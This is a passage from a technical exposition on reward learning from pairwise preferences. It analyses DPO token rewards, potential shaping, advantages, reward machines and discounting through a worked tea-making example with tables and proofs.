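The optimal policy then chooses each token with probability

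π(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp((r(h, a) + V(ha) − V(h))/α)

Dividing by π_ref, taking the logarithm and multiplying by α gives

r_DPO(h, a) = r(h, a) + V(ha) − V(h)

DPO's token reward is the original reward plus the change in V, a potential that depends on the history. All answers to the same prompt start at the same V and end at 0, so their total rewards fall by the same amount.

For the tea with α = 1 and an even reference, take the reward that gives everything at the last step. Then V(A) = ln((e⁰ + e³)/2) = 2.355, V(B) = ln((e¹ + e⁰)/2) = 0.620, and V at the start is 1.825. The token rewards, with small discrepancies from rounding, are:

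| Trajectory | First token | Second token | Total | Original total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.531 | −2.355 | −1.825 | 0 |
| AB | 0.531 | 0.645 | 1.175 | 3 |
| BA | −1.205 | 0.380 | −0.825 | 1 |
| BB | −1.205 | −0.620 | −1.825 | 0 |

The totals of AB and BA still differ by 2, as they must.

Suppose the true reward had been the one with p = −100, where placing the cup first earns −100 and the second step makes up for it. V(A) would be 102.355, and DPO's reward for the first token would be −100 + 102.355 − 1.825 = 0.53, as before. DPO gives the same token rewards whatever the true split was, so the token rewards contain no information about the split.

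Only this potential makes the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1. That requirement puts one condition on the token rewards at every unfinished text, including the bare prompt. The tea example has three such texts (the start, A and B), and the totals leave three numbers free, counting the constant, so the conditions fix everything that the choices left open. They allow every pattern of choices that fits the Bradley-Terry model, as Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2024.

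### The designer's part in the numbers

Both α and the reference policy are the designer's decisions, and both change how DPO divides a total. Each row of this table predicts the same choices:

| Setting | A first | B after A | B first | A after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, even reference | 0.531 | 0.645 | −1.205 | 0.380 |
| α = 0.1, even reference | 0.069 | 0.069 | −1.931 | 0.069 |
| α = 10, even reference | 0.535 | 1.388 | −0.565 | 0.488 |
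| α = 1, reference pours 90% of the time after placing | 0.596 | 0.100 | −1.684 | 0.380 |

V is a forecast of the total, and α controls how optimistic it is. As α approaches zero, V approaches the forecast that assumes best play. As α grows very large, V approaches the average under the reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's split therefore lies between the splits for best play and random play, except for the reward at the start.

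The last row shows the effect of the reference policy. Pouring the tea after placing the cup makes AB the best trajectory, but the reward for pouring drops from 0.645 to 0.100 when the reference policy would usually pour anyway.

### Do these numbers measure a token's contribution?

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues gave an example suggesting that a model trained on comparisons of whole summaries can identify individual wrong tokens. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. They then computed token rewards with a model that had been trained with DPO on summary comparisons. The rewards of the wrong tokens stood out, even for the second error, which followed the first in the text, while the rewards of the other tokens barely changed. They describe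 this as qualitative evidence that calls for a larger study.

Such examples can work because the two summaries share the same history up to the first changed token, so V(h) cancels when one compares the two alternatives. The remaining difference is in how good an answer the model can still write after each token. In the tea example, A's reward at the first step exceeds B's by 0.531 + 1.205 = 1.736, which is V(A) − V(B) when all the reward comes at the end. A DPO token reward therefore measures how a token changes the prospects of the answer, given α and the reference. This can be a reasonable meaning of "contribution", but it is a forecast about the answer, not the evaluator's judgment of the token.

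The same paper provides some evidence that the forecasts are useful. In beam search, a program extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. Keeping five partial answers raised the DPO model's win rate by 10 to 15% over keeping one. With more than five, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell.

DPO's token rewards look worse in other examples. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that, in answers to a school maths problem, DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, and overlooked decisive numbers such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this partly to the link between reward and probability, because a poorly trained model can be confident about a wrong token, and partly to the reference model, which can produce outliers. *Towards Efficient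 and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also compares token rewards on a pair of answers, and finds that a variant called DPO-BMC picks out the critical words better than DPO.

Chen and colleagues train a separate model, Q-RM, on preference data and use its raw scores for each token as rewards. In their example, Q-RM rewards the correct "0.05" and penalises the wrong "$135". Language models trained on these rewards scored an average of 4.56 percentage points higher on maths problems than a token-level baseline. This improvement is a good reason to train on Q-RM's rewards, but it does not establish that they are the tokens' true contributions, because other ways of splitting the total reward among tokens predict the preference choices equally well.

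The sign of a DPO token reward is also easy to misread, because a slightly negative reward is not evidence that the token did harm. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) show that the average log ratio over the reference policy's own tokens is never positive, and is negative whenever the trained policy differs from the reference. At the first step of the tea example, the average is (0.531 − 1.205)/2 = −0.337.

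*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) defines a token's contribution without using log ratios. It takes an existing model that scores reasoning steps and measures how much the score changes when a null token replaces the original. This gives every token a definite value, but the value depends on how the model scores texts with a token missing, and evaluators may never have compared such texts.

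In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used maths problems to measure whether token rewards push a model towards higher expected accuracy in ways that rewarding whole answers cannot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the right direction and 0 is none, a log-ratio reward scored −0.01, the same as rewards shuffled at random within each answer. Rewards based on changes in the estimated chance of success scored 0.84. The log-ratio reward was a control modelled on PRIME, which learns from whether answers are correct, so the result may not apply to models that DPO has trained on human comparisons.

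Even with a good forecast, single tokens may be too small a unit. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) notes that each token's credit depends on the wording and on how the tokenizer splits the text. The credit of a whole reasoning step depends only on the forecasts before and after it, because the intermediate forecasts cancel when the token credits are added. If a step's credit is spread evenly over m tokens, detecting one token's share also takes about m² times as many samples as detecting the whole, or 400 times as many for a 20-token step.

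### Token credit during training

Odd token rewards might come from unfinished training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue for this explanation in *Se-DPO*, where they tracked how DPO's token rewards change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, for one pass through 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference data set, with a penalty weight of 0.1. At 15 evenly spaced checkpoints, they computed token rewards on the same 200 samples and ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their rewards.

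Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there late in training. Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking somewhat predicts the late one, but almost half of the tokens labeled "important" early would lose that label later.

A second experiment used the paper's own method, Se-DPO, which multiplies each token's log ratio by a learned credit. A small network computes the credit from the size of the log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that point. The overlap between the early and final top fifths was 33.6%. The overlaps in the two experiments describe different quantities in different runs, so they do not show that learned credit is less stable than DPO's own rewards. The correlation with the final credits rose from 0.493 to 1, but it had to reach 1 because the last checkpoint is compared with itself.

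Some of this movement is unsurprising because training starts with the policy equal to the reference. Every log ratio is then zero, so the first rankings reflect very small differences. The totals also change during training, so the measurements do not isolate changes in how a fixed total is divided among tokens. If the rankings settle, they are reproducible, but a stable split is still only one of many that fit the choices. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that potential shaping leaves token rewards ambiguous and adopt the log ratio as a convention.

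The convention works well as a training method on some tests. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and preference labels from a reward model, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version that froze the credits early in training. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Se-DPO scored 6.9, against 8.2 for DPO.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

A designer who only wants a good policy doesn't need the true step rewards, and can use any that lead to the same optimum. Two popular candidates come from letting some policy μ finish the answer from each point. One is the Q-value, written Qμ(h, a) for token a after text h. The other is the advantage, which subtracts what μ would have achieved from h anyway:

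Aμ(h, a) = Qμ(h, a) − Vμ(h)

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy μ, however bad, is safe: a policy that maximises the sum of the advantages also maximises the true return. They use a standard result about the difference in performance between two policies, but for text the proof follows directly from potentials. Appending a token involves no chance, so Qμ(h, a) = r(h, a) + Vμ(ha), and therefore

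Aμ(h, a) = r(h, a) + Vμ(ha) − Vμ(h)

This reward is the original reward plus the change in the potential Vμ, which is 0 at the end of every answer. Every total therefore falls by μ's expected return, so the ranking stays the same. If the environment is random, as when a user replies, chance may shift a single trajectory's total by a different amount, but the expected return of every policy still falls by the same constant.

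In the tea example, one could take μ to be a policy that picks at random, or a hopeless one that always places the cup and never pours:

| Step rewards | A first | B after A | Total AB | B first | A after B | Total BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, random μ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advantage, μ always places the cup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO, α = 1, even reference | 0.531 | 0.645 | 1.175 | −1.205 | 0.380 | −0.825 |

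Pouring first counts as good in one row and bad in the other two, but AB scores 2 higher than BA in all three. Rewards that are safe to train on therefore don't necessarily measure contribution, which is a much stronger requirement.

Q-values lack the subtraction. Their sum along an answer is

true total + Vμ(h₁) + … + Vμ(h_T₋₁)

so the agent collects each forecast and never gives it back. The tea is too lopsided for this to change the best trajectory, since AB always gets at least 3 and BA at most 2. In the counterexample by Jia and colleagues, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. The second action can then earn 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The best policy goes to b and earns 1. Let μ go to b and always take the worse second action, in b and in c alike. The forecasts are then 0 for b and 1/2 for c, which gives these sums for the best second action in each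 state:

| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on the Q-values goes to c and loses a third of the achievable return. The problem can be worse when answers differ in length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 at the end. If a ten-step answer's chance of success stays at 60%, its Q-values have an expected sum of 6, while the expected sum for a three-step answer with a 90% chance is only 2.7.

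In practice, one has to estimate the advantages. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting loss in return by an amount that grows with the estimation error, the number of steps, and how often the policies being compared visit situations that are rare in the data. The bound doesn't account for the computation needed to make the estimates. Singh and colleagues estimated the chance of success by cutting each answer at five points and having the model finish it several times from each. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding these step rewards improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over rewarding only the final answer, after the same number of updates. But the extra continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With equal token budgets, training with step rewards got through 50 updates, compared with 584 when only the final answer was rewarded, and accuracy was 14.3 points lower.

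### A condition on the order of actions

Potentials give one way to make step rewards safe, but they are not the only way. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, a paper from October 2026, state the exact condition. For each history h, let S(h) be the set of actions with which the agent can still achieve the highest sum of step rewards, and let O(h) be the set with which it can still achieve the best final outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome, at every history considered, if and only if

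S(h) ⊆ O(h) at each of those histories

The proof depends on whether S(h) ever contains an action outside O(h). If it does, a policy may choose that action and still be optimal for the step rewards, even if the action only ties with one in O(h). If it doesn't, every policy that is optimal for the step rewards chooses only actions in O(h).

The condition applies to the best achievable sum, not to the reward of a single step. A history potential that is zero at the end meets the condition because it changes the achievable sum of every action at a given history by the same amount. Other changes can also meet the condition, such as raising the tea's AB total from 3 to 4.

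Wu and colleagues also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. It requires the achievable sums to differ from the achievable outcomes by less than half the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one. In the tea example, the gaps are 2 at the start, 3 after placing the cup and 1 after pouring, so an error below 0.5 is always safe. The reward with p = −100 fails this test by a wide margin but is still safe, because its errors are the same for both actions at each history.

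Whether the condition holds can depend on how much the agent discounts later rewards. If the rewards are the advantages for the policy that always places the cup, an agent might multiply the second step's reward by a discount γ when choosing its first action. Placing the cup first is then worth 0 + 3γ and pouring first is worth 1 + 0, so the agent pours first if γ is below 1/3. An agent that adds the advantages up without discounting places the cup first, because that is worth 3.

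Wu and colleagues tested this effect in a small task where an agent queries noisy tools, with a penalty for each query, and then guesses a hidden target. The step reward measured immediate progress, and γ controlled how much later progress counted towards an earlier action. They examined histories where the optimal policy and a short-sighted one disagree. With γ = 0, the trained models behaved like the short-sighted policy. Between γ = 0.5 and 0.7, they switched to agreeing more often with the optimal policy than with the short-sighted one, and histories meeting the condition came to outnumber those violating it. The violations disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising γ further made little difference to behaviour. A pretrained language model given plain-English descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. In all these experiments,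 the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand and could compute the optimal policy exactly, so they could check the condition directly.

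## Limiting how much of the history the reward may use

Few tasks need a reward that depends on the whole history. In the tea example, the reward only needs to take into account whether the cup is already on the table. A designer can keep a small record of this kind, called a memory state, and update it after each step by a fixed rule. The reward for a step may then depend on the step number, the current state, the memory state, the action and the next state, but on nothing else in the history. A point is a combination of step number, state and memory state.

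Limiting how much of the history the reward may use shrinks the equivalence class. Suppose two return-equivalent rewards r and r′ use the same memory. By the history-potential theorem, some history potential Φ connects them. If two histories h and k reach the same point, then Φ(h) = Φ(k).

To prove this, choose any continuation of h that runs to the end of the episode. The same continuation can follow k, because the transitions are Markov. Let D be the amount by which r′ exceeds r over the continuation. D is the same after h as after k, since both rewards depend only on the points and actions along the way. Φ is the excess accumulated so far, and every complete trajectory has a total excess of c, so

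Φ(h) + D = c and Φ(k) + D = c

The two values of Φ must therefore agree. Conversely, any function of the point that is 0 at the start and c at every end gives another return-equivalent reward with the same memory.

The proof still works when each start state has its own constant, if we put the constants at the start instead of the end. Then Φ is 0 at every end, and Φ(h) = Φ(k) = −D.

In the two-step tea example, placing and pouring lead to different memory states, so p and q both stay free. The limit matters in longer episodes, where many histories reach the same point. With twenty steps, two actions and one physical state, the numbers are:

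| | Whole history | Step number and whether a cup has been placed |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 2,097,150 | 78 |
| Free numbers, including the constant | 1,048,575 | 39 |
| Pairs to compare | 1,048,575 | 39 |

About half of the step rewards are free in both columns, so the limit hardly changes the share that the choices leave undetermined. It does reduce the amount of data needed, provided that the 39 pairs are well chosen.

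### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard form of such a memory, the reward machine. The machine has a finite set of memory states, called nodes here, and starts in one of them. A labelling function turns each step into a list of events, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". The current node and these events determine the next node, and the current node also determines which reward function applies.

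In their main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine moves from its first node to its second when the robot gets the coffee. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward. Reaching the office without coffee earns nothing, so the reward depends on the node as well as the robot's position. Adding the node to the state makes the reward Markov. For discounted rewards, Skalse and colleagues' theorem then applies, with a potential that depends on both the position and the node.

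A machine with one node can express any Markov reward. More nodes let the reward depend on the order of events, on loops and on conditions, but no finite machine can keep an unlimited count of the robot's visits to a place. In episodes of fixed length, even this restriction disappears because a machine could have one node for every history, so the real restriction is the number of nodes.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also put potentials on the nodes to speed up learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee machine's potentials are −0.9 at the first node, −1 at the second and 0 at the end. Every step the robot spends without coffee earns an extra 0.09, and every step with coffee earns an extra 0.1. Breaking a decoration earns an extra 0.9 or 1, which looks like a mistake. They would have preferred a different potential for bad endings, but shaping requires the same potential at every ending.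 The shaping adds 0.9 to the discounted total of every episode, however it ends, so comparisons of these totals don't change.

### Different memories, different step rewards

A machine whose rewards don't depend on the step number restricts the tea rewards further. Suppose it stores only whether the cup is on the table. Pouring without a cup then earns the same reward at both steps. BB consists of two such pours and has a total of 0, so each pour earns 0. BA has a total of 1, so placing the cup on an empty table must earn 1. The totals of AA and AB determine the other two rewards. Only the common constant remains free, and half of it is added to the reward at each step.

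A machine that remembers only whether the tea has been poured is just as small and also fits all four totals:

| Step | Remembers the cup | Remembers the tea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A, then A | −1 | 0 |
| A, then B | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| B, then A | 1 | −2 |
| B, then B | 0 | −3 |

Pouring the tea first earns 0 under one machine and 3 under the other, yet the two machines predict the same choices. Preferring the smallest machine doesn't help choose between them, because both have two nodes. A machine with three nodes (start, after placing and after pouring) would fit with any p and q. A memory limit can thus make the step rewards look fully determined by the comparisons when the designer's choice of memory determined them.

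### Counting the unknowns

Drago and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, count the unknowns for rewards that depend on the step number, state and action. They write a trajectory as a list of state-action pairs, one per step, and allow every possible list. With two states, two actions and three steps, there are four pairs to choose from at each step and 4³ = 64 trajectories. Here is their count beside those for other kinds of reward:

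| Reward may depend on | Step rewards | Free, including the constant | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 | 4 + 16 + 1 = 21 | 63 |
| Step number, state, action, and whether action A has occurred before | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 15 |
| Step number, state and action | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 3 | 9 |
| State and action | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The three free numbers in the third row are one constant per step. For example, adding 5 to all four rewards at step 1 and subtracting 5 from all four at step 2 leaves every total the same. The memory-limited theorem gives the same count. Any pair can follow any other, so all histories of the same length have the same possible continuations, and the potential can depend only on the step number. It therefore has three values, one after step 1, one after step 2 and one at the end.

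The count of three free numbers assumes that every trajectory is possible. If the action alone determined the next state, only 16 trajectories could occur, and five numbers would be free. The potential could then take a different value in each state after the first step, and again after the second. A more predictable environment can therefore leave a Markov reward more ambiguous, because fewer combinations of steps occur.

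### When the reward has too little memory

The price of these savings is that the restriction may be false, as it is for the tea. A Markov reward can then only approximate the true totals. In their 2025 paper, Drago and colleagues do this by least squares. They give each trajectory a row of zeros and ones that marks which state-action pair occurs at each step. If B is the matrix of these rows, r the list of step rewards and u the list of true totals, the fit minimises

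‖u − Br‖²

which is the sum of the squared errors over all trajectories. For the tea, the result is:

| Trajectory | True total | Markov fit | Predicted chance of beating BA | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| AB | 3 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| BA | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| BB | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

The fit still ranks AB highest, so an agent that can choose freely loses nothing. But it reverses the order of AA and BA. Suppose the kettle goes cold after the first step, so the agent can pour only at the start and must choose between AA and BA. An agent trained on the fit places the cup twice and serves no tea, for a true total of 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from BA.

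Any Markov reward that correctly puts AB above BB must also put AA above BA, so the reversal is not caused by using squared error. AA differs from BA only in the first action, as AB does from BB, so both differences in total reward equal r₁(A) − r₁(B). This holds even if the reward varies with the step number. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, with all six pairs equally common, gives totals of 1.31 for AB, 0.65 for AA and BB, and 0 for BA, the same order as the squared-error fit.

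The original method starts from a ranking instead of known totals. It chooses u and r together, with the best trajectory at 1, the worst at 0 and a minimum gap ε between neighbours in the ranking. For the tea ranking, this puts BA only ε above AA and BB, because a Markov reward can fit BA most easily when its value is low. Bradley-Terry choices would place BA a third of the way from 0 to 1. When such choices are available, it makes sense to take u from them and fit only r.

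### How much return the fit can cost

Drago and colleagues also bound the damage. If η is the sum of squared errors, then a policy that is optimal for the fit loses at most

2√η

of true expected return. The argument has two steps. First, replacing the true totals by the fitted ones changes the value of any policy by at most the largest error on a single trajectory. This can make the true best policy look worse and another policy look better, so the loss is at most twice the largest error. Second, the largest error is at most √η.

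The second step can make the bound much looser. In the tea example, every error is 1, so η = 4 and the bound 2√η is 4, which is uninformative because the true totals span only 3. Twice the largest error is 2, which is informative because it is less than that span. With about a million trajectories and an error of 0.1 on each, twice the largest error is 0.2, while 2√η is about 205.

The 2026 paper cites the 2025 bound when it describes the cost of using a Markov substitute as a "slight" loss of performance. Whether the loss is slight depends on the evaluator. Suppose someone doesn't mind the order of cup and tea, and finds two cups marginally better than a puddle:

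| Trajectory | True total | Markov fit |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| AB | 3 | 1.55 |
| BA | 3 | 1.55 |
| BB | 0 | 1.45 |

The agent now places the cup twice and loses 2.8 of a possible 3. The tighter bound, twice the largest error, is 2.9, so it could hardly be improved in this case. The task depends on combining two different actions, which a Markov reward cannot express, and the fitted reward makes the small preference for a second cup the whole objective.

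### A problem with the closed form

Drago and colleagues solve the least-squares problem with the formula

r = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀu

The inverse exists only if the columns of B are linearly independent. A footnote in the 2025 paper says that including all trajectories ensures this, but that is true only for episodes of one step. In longer episodes, every trajectory contains exactly one state-action pair at step 1 and exactly one at step 2. The columns for step 1 therefore add up to a column of ones, and so do the columns for step 2. For the tea, with the columns in the order A first, B first, A second, B second, the matrix is:

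| | A first | B first | A second | B second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding 1 to both first-step rewards and subtracting 1 from both second-step rewards leaves every trajectory's total unchanged, so B has rank 3 instead of 4 and BᵀB has no inverse. In the example with two states, two actions and three steps, the rank is 10 instead of 12. The 2026 paper's ambiguity of one constant per step arises in the same way, except that comparisons also cannot detect a constant added to every total.

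The error is easy to repair and does not affect the bound. The fitted totals Br are the closest point to u among all the totals that a Markov reward can produce, and there is only one such point. The step rewards behind them are not unique. For any number t, the rewards

r₁(A) = 1 + t, r₁(B) = t, r₂(A) = −t, r₂(B) = 1 − t

give the fitted tea totals of 1, 2, 0 and 1. Replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here has t = 0. It gives 1 for placing first, 1 for pouring second and 0 otherwise. That is a convenient convention, but the choices provide no evidence for it.

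### Can the data reveal that memory is missing?

If evaluators compare enough trajectories, their comparisons will contradict a false restriction. In the tea example with β = 1, the log-odds are 3 for AB over AA and −1 for BB over BA, but any Markov reward would make them equal. Similarly, if two histories lead to the same node of a reward machine, the difference in return between any two continuations must be the same after both histories.

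The test works only if the data include the right trajectories. Suppose nobody ever compares BB with anything. A Markov reward can then fit AA, AB and BA perfectly, and it predicts

BB = AB + BA − AA = 3 + 1 − 0 = 4

The agent learns that the best plan is to pour tea onto the table twice. Nothing in the data indicates a problem, even though both actions appear at both steps, so every number in the Markov reward has appeared in some comparison. A history-dependent reward would leave BB's total undetermined.

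Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove a related result about models of an environment rather than rewards. In their example, an agent can wait or run to the end of a maze. One model has a memory and predicts that running reveals a cue from the start. The other has no memory and predicts a coin flip. If the agent always waits, it visits every memory state, but the two models agree on the probability of every observation, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. Their algorithm searches for an action that would distinguish two given models, and in this example it finds running. In the tea example, the missing experiment is a comparison that includes BB.

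### Learning the memory itself

So far the designer has chosen the memory, but an algorithm can also try to find it. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents one such algorithm, REMAP. It queries a teacher about which of two sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. It keeps a table with beginnings of sequences as rows and endings as columns, and the entries start as unknowns. Whenever the teacher judges two sequences equally good, REMAP merges their unknowns, and beginnings with identical rows become candidates for the same node.

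Once the table is complete enough, REMAP builds a candidate machine and the teacher checks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a sequence that the machine gets wrong, together with its correct value. With exact answers, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine after a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Preferences cannot replace these corrections, because even noiseless preferences reveal only an order, not values. The values also belong to the node where a sequence ends, whereas trajectory comparisons depend on a sum of rewards. For sums, requiring identical rows would be too strict, because two histories can have different rewards so far and still share a node, as long as the differences between their continuations match.

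Other work infers the machine from behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the learner knows how an optimal agent acts after each sequence of events, but sees neither the rewards nor the nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two sequences, these must lead to different nodes. A solver then looks for the smallest machine that respects all such differences. Given an upper limit n on the number of nodes and an environment with S states, sequences of length Sn² are enough to find a machine that produces the same behaviour. For a four-room patrol task with 16 cells and four nodes, that would mean 256 steps, but in practice six were enough to recover the machine's structure. (In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the same researchers drop the assumption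 that the learner sees the events, and let it request extensions of trajectories.)

One of their 2025 examples shows how a limit on the machine's size can hide a distinction that matters. A robot has to stack blocks in one configuration and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns 1 at every later step, while the forbidden route earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The solver found more than 1,000 machine structures that fit the behaviour when allowed up to four nodes, but only one, apart from renaming the nodes, when allowed up to three. The true machine has four. Trajectory comparisons could separate success from failure because the total rewards differ, even though the behaviour afterwards is the same.

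## Which ambiguities change the optimal policy

Comparisons of complete trajectories leave much of a history-dependent reward undetermined, but this does no harm to an agent that maximises its expected total reward in the same environment. To prove it, let P(τ | π) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ. This is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so the reward doesn't appear in it. The value of π under a reward r is

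V(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

A return-equivalent reward r′ gives every trajectory a return of G(τ) + c. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

V′(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · (G(τ) + c) = V(π) + c.

Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies is the same under r and r′. If β is unknown, the values become λV(π) + c for some positive λ, which also preserves the ranking.

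The policy can use the whole history, use only the physical state, or choose at random. Suppose a tea-making agent has no memory and no clock, so it can only pour with some fixed probability x at each step. It produces AB and BA with probability x(1 − x) each, and its value is 4x(1 − x). The best such policy pours half the time and earns 1 on average, whether p is 0 or −100. Arjona-Medina and colleagues state the same conclusion in their Theorem 1: redistributing a delayed reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. They don't require the redistributed reward to be Markov.

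An agent that reconsiders its plan partway through also makes the same choices, because after a history h, the remaining return under r′ is higher by c − Φ(h) whatever the agent does next. For example, with p = −100, an agent that has placed the cup can then earn 100 by placing it again or 103 by pouring, so pouring is still better by 3.

All this assumes that the agent adds up rewards the same way as the model fitted to the choices. Dropping Preference Transformer's weights breaks this assumption, as do several ordinary practices.

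### Information the optimum does not need

Comparisons often reveal more than an agent needs to find the best policy. Take the unreliable pot again, and suppose that pouring after placing the cup works half the time. The total is 3 if tea comes out and 0 if it doesn't, so the attempt is worth 1.5 on average, compared with a guaranteed 1 for BA. If the totals were 5 and −2 instead, the attempt would still be worth 1.5, and no policy's value would change. But an evaluator with β = 1 would prefer the trajectory with tea 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, so comparisons reveal the change.

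Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the random next state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

The reward can move between lucky and unlucky outcomes of one action as long as the action's average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two Markov rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Bradley-Terry comparisons with known β reveal both the redistribution and the scaling. (Comparisons without noise can reveal too little, since the order of trajectories doesn't always determine the best gamble.)

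Even more changes are harmless if only the optimal policies matter. Skalse and Abate describe them all with a function ψ, which assigns a new value to each state. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is a ψ such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. One can choose ψ freely, give each optimal action just enough reward to reach it, and let every other action fall short by any amount.

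The same recipe works for the tea if each history counts as a state and γ = 1. Let ψ be 4 at the start, 2 after placing, 7 after pouring and 0 at the end. The optimal actions then need rewards of 2 for placing first, 2 for pouring next, and 7 for placing after pouring. The other three can be anything small enough, such as −10 for pouring first, 1 for placing twice and 0 for pouring twice:

| Trajectory | Original total | New total |
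|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 3 |
| AB | 3 | 4 |
| BA | 1 | −3 |
| BB | 0 | −10 |

The best next action at every history is unchanged, but AA's total is now 6 higher than BA's. An evaluator with β = 1 who followed the new totals would choose AA over BA 99.8% of the time, instead of 27%.

Such a reward is safe only if training finds the optimum. An agent that never discovers AB would choose AA under the new reward but BA under the original. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms are often not guaranteed to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Return-equivalence preserves this ranking, which gives comparisons an advantage over learning from an optimal agent's behaviour.

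### Discounting after an undiscounted fit

Designers often fit a reward to undiscounted sums and then train an agent that discounts. For the tea, the discounted totals are p + γ(3 − p) for AB and q + γ(1 − q) for BA, so AB is ahead by

2γ + (1 − γ)(p − q).

With γ = 1, the split drops out and the gap is 2. With any smaller γ, p and q matter. At γ = 0.5, three rewards that fit the choices perfectly give these results:

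| Reward | p | q | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward machine that remembers the cup | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Reward machine that remembers the tea | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

An agent trained on the machine that keeps track of the tea pours the tea onto the table before fetching a cup, because it gets a reward of 3 immediately and the later penalty of 2 counts for half as much.

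BA wins whenever q − p exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5, 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99. A discount factor close to 1 therefore offers some protection in practice, because a learner that prefers small rewards is unlikely to find such a lopsided split, but it offers no guarantee. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that data that leave all potential shaping open cannot guarantee the right optimal policy under any other discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. Two rewards that fit the same data can be the greatest possible distance apart on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, however close the two discount factors are. Comparisons leave slightly less open, because the potential must be equal at all start states when evaluators compare across them. The p and q in the tea example satisfy that condition, so it doesn't rule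 them out.

The simplest remedy is to fit the reward with the same discount factor that the agent will use. If the fit is already done and all episodes have the same length, the reward can all be moved to the last step, because discounting then multiplies every total by the same number. In deterministic tasks, the forecast that assumes best play is also safe. It gives a reward of 0 to every optimal step and a negative reward to every mistake, so no amount of discounting makes a mistake preferable.

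Comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that such a clip has the same return for every γ. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or wait one step for 3. It should wait if γ is above 2/3, but an evaluator who compares single steps makes the same choices whatever γ is. Knox and colleagues add that the most prominent applications to language models use one-step clips, which leaves the choice of γ arbitrary.

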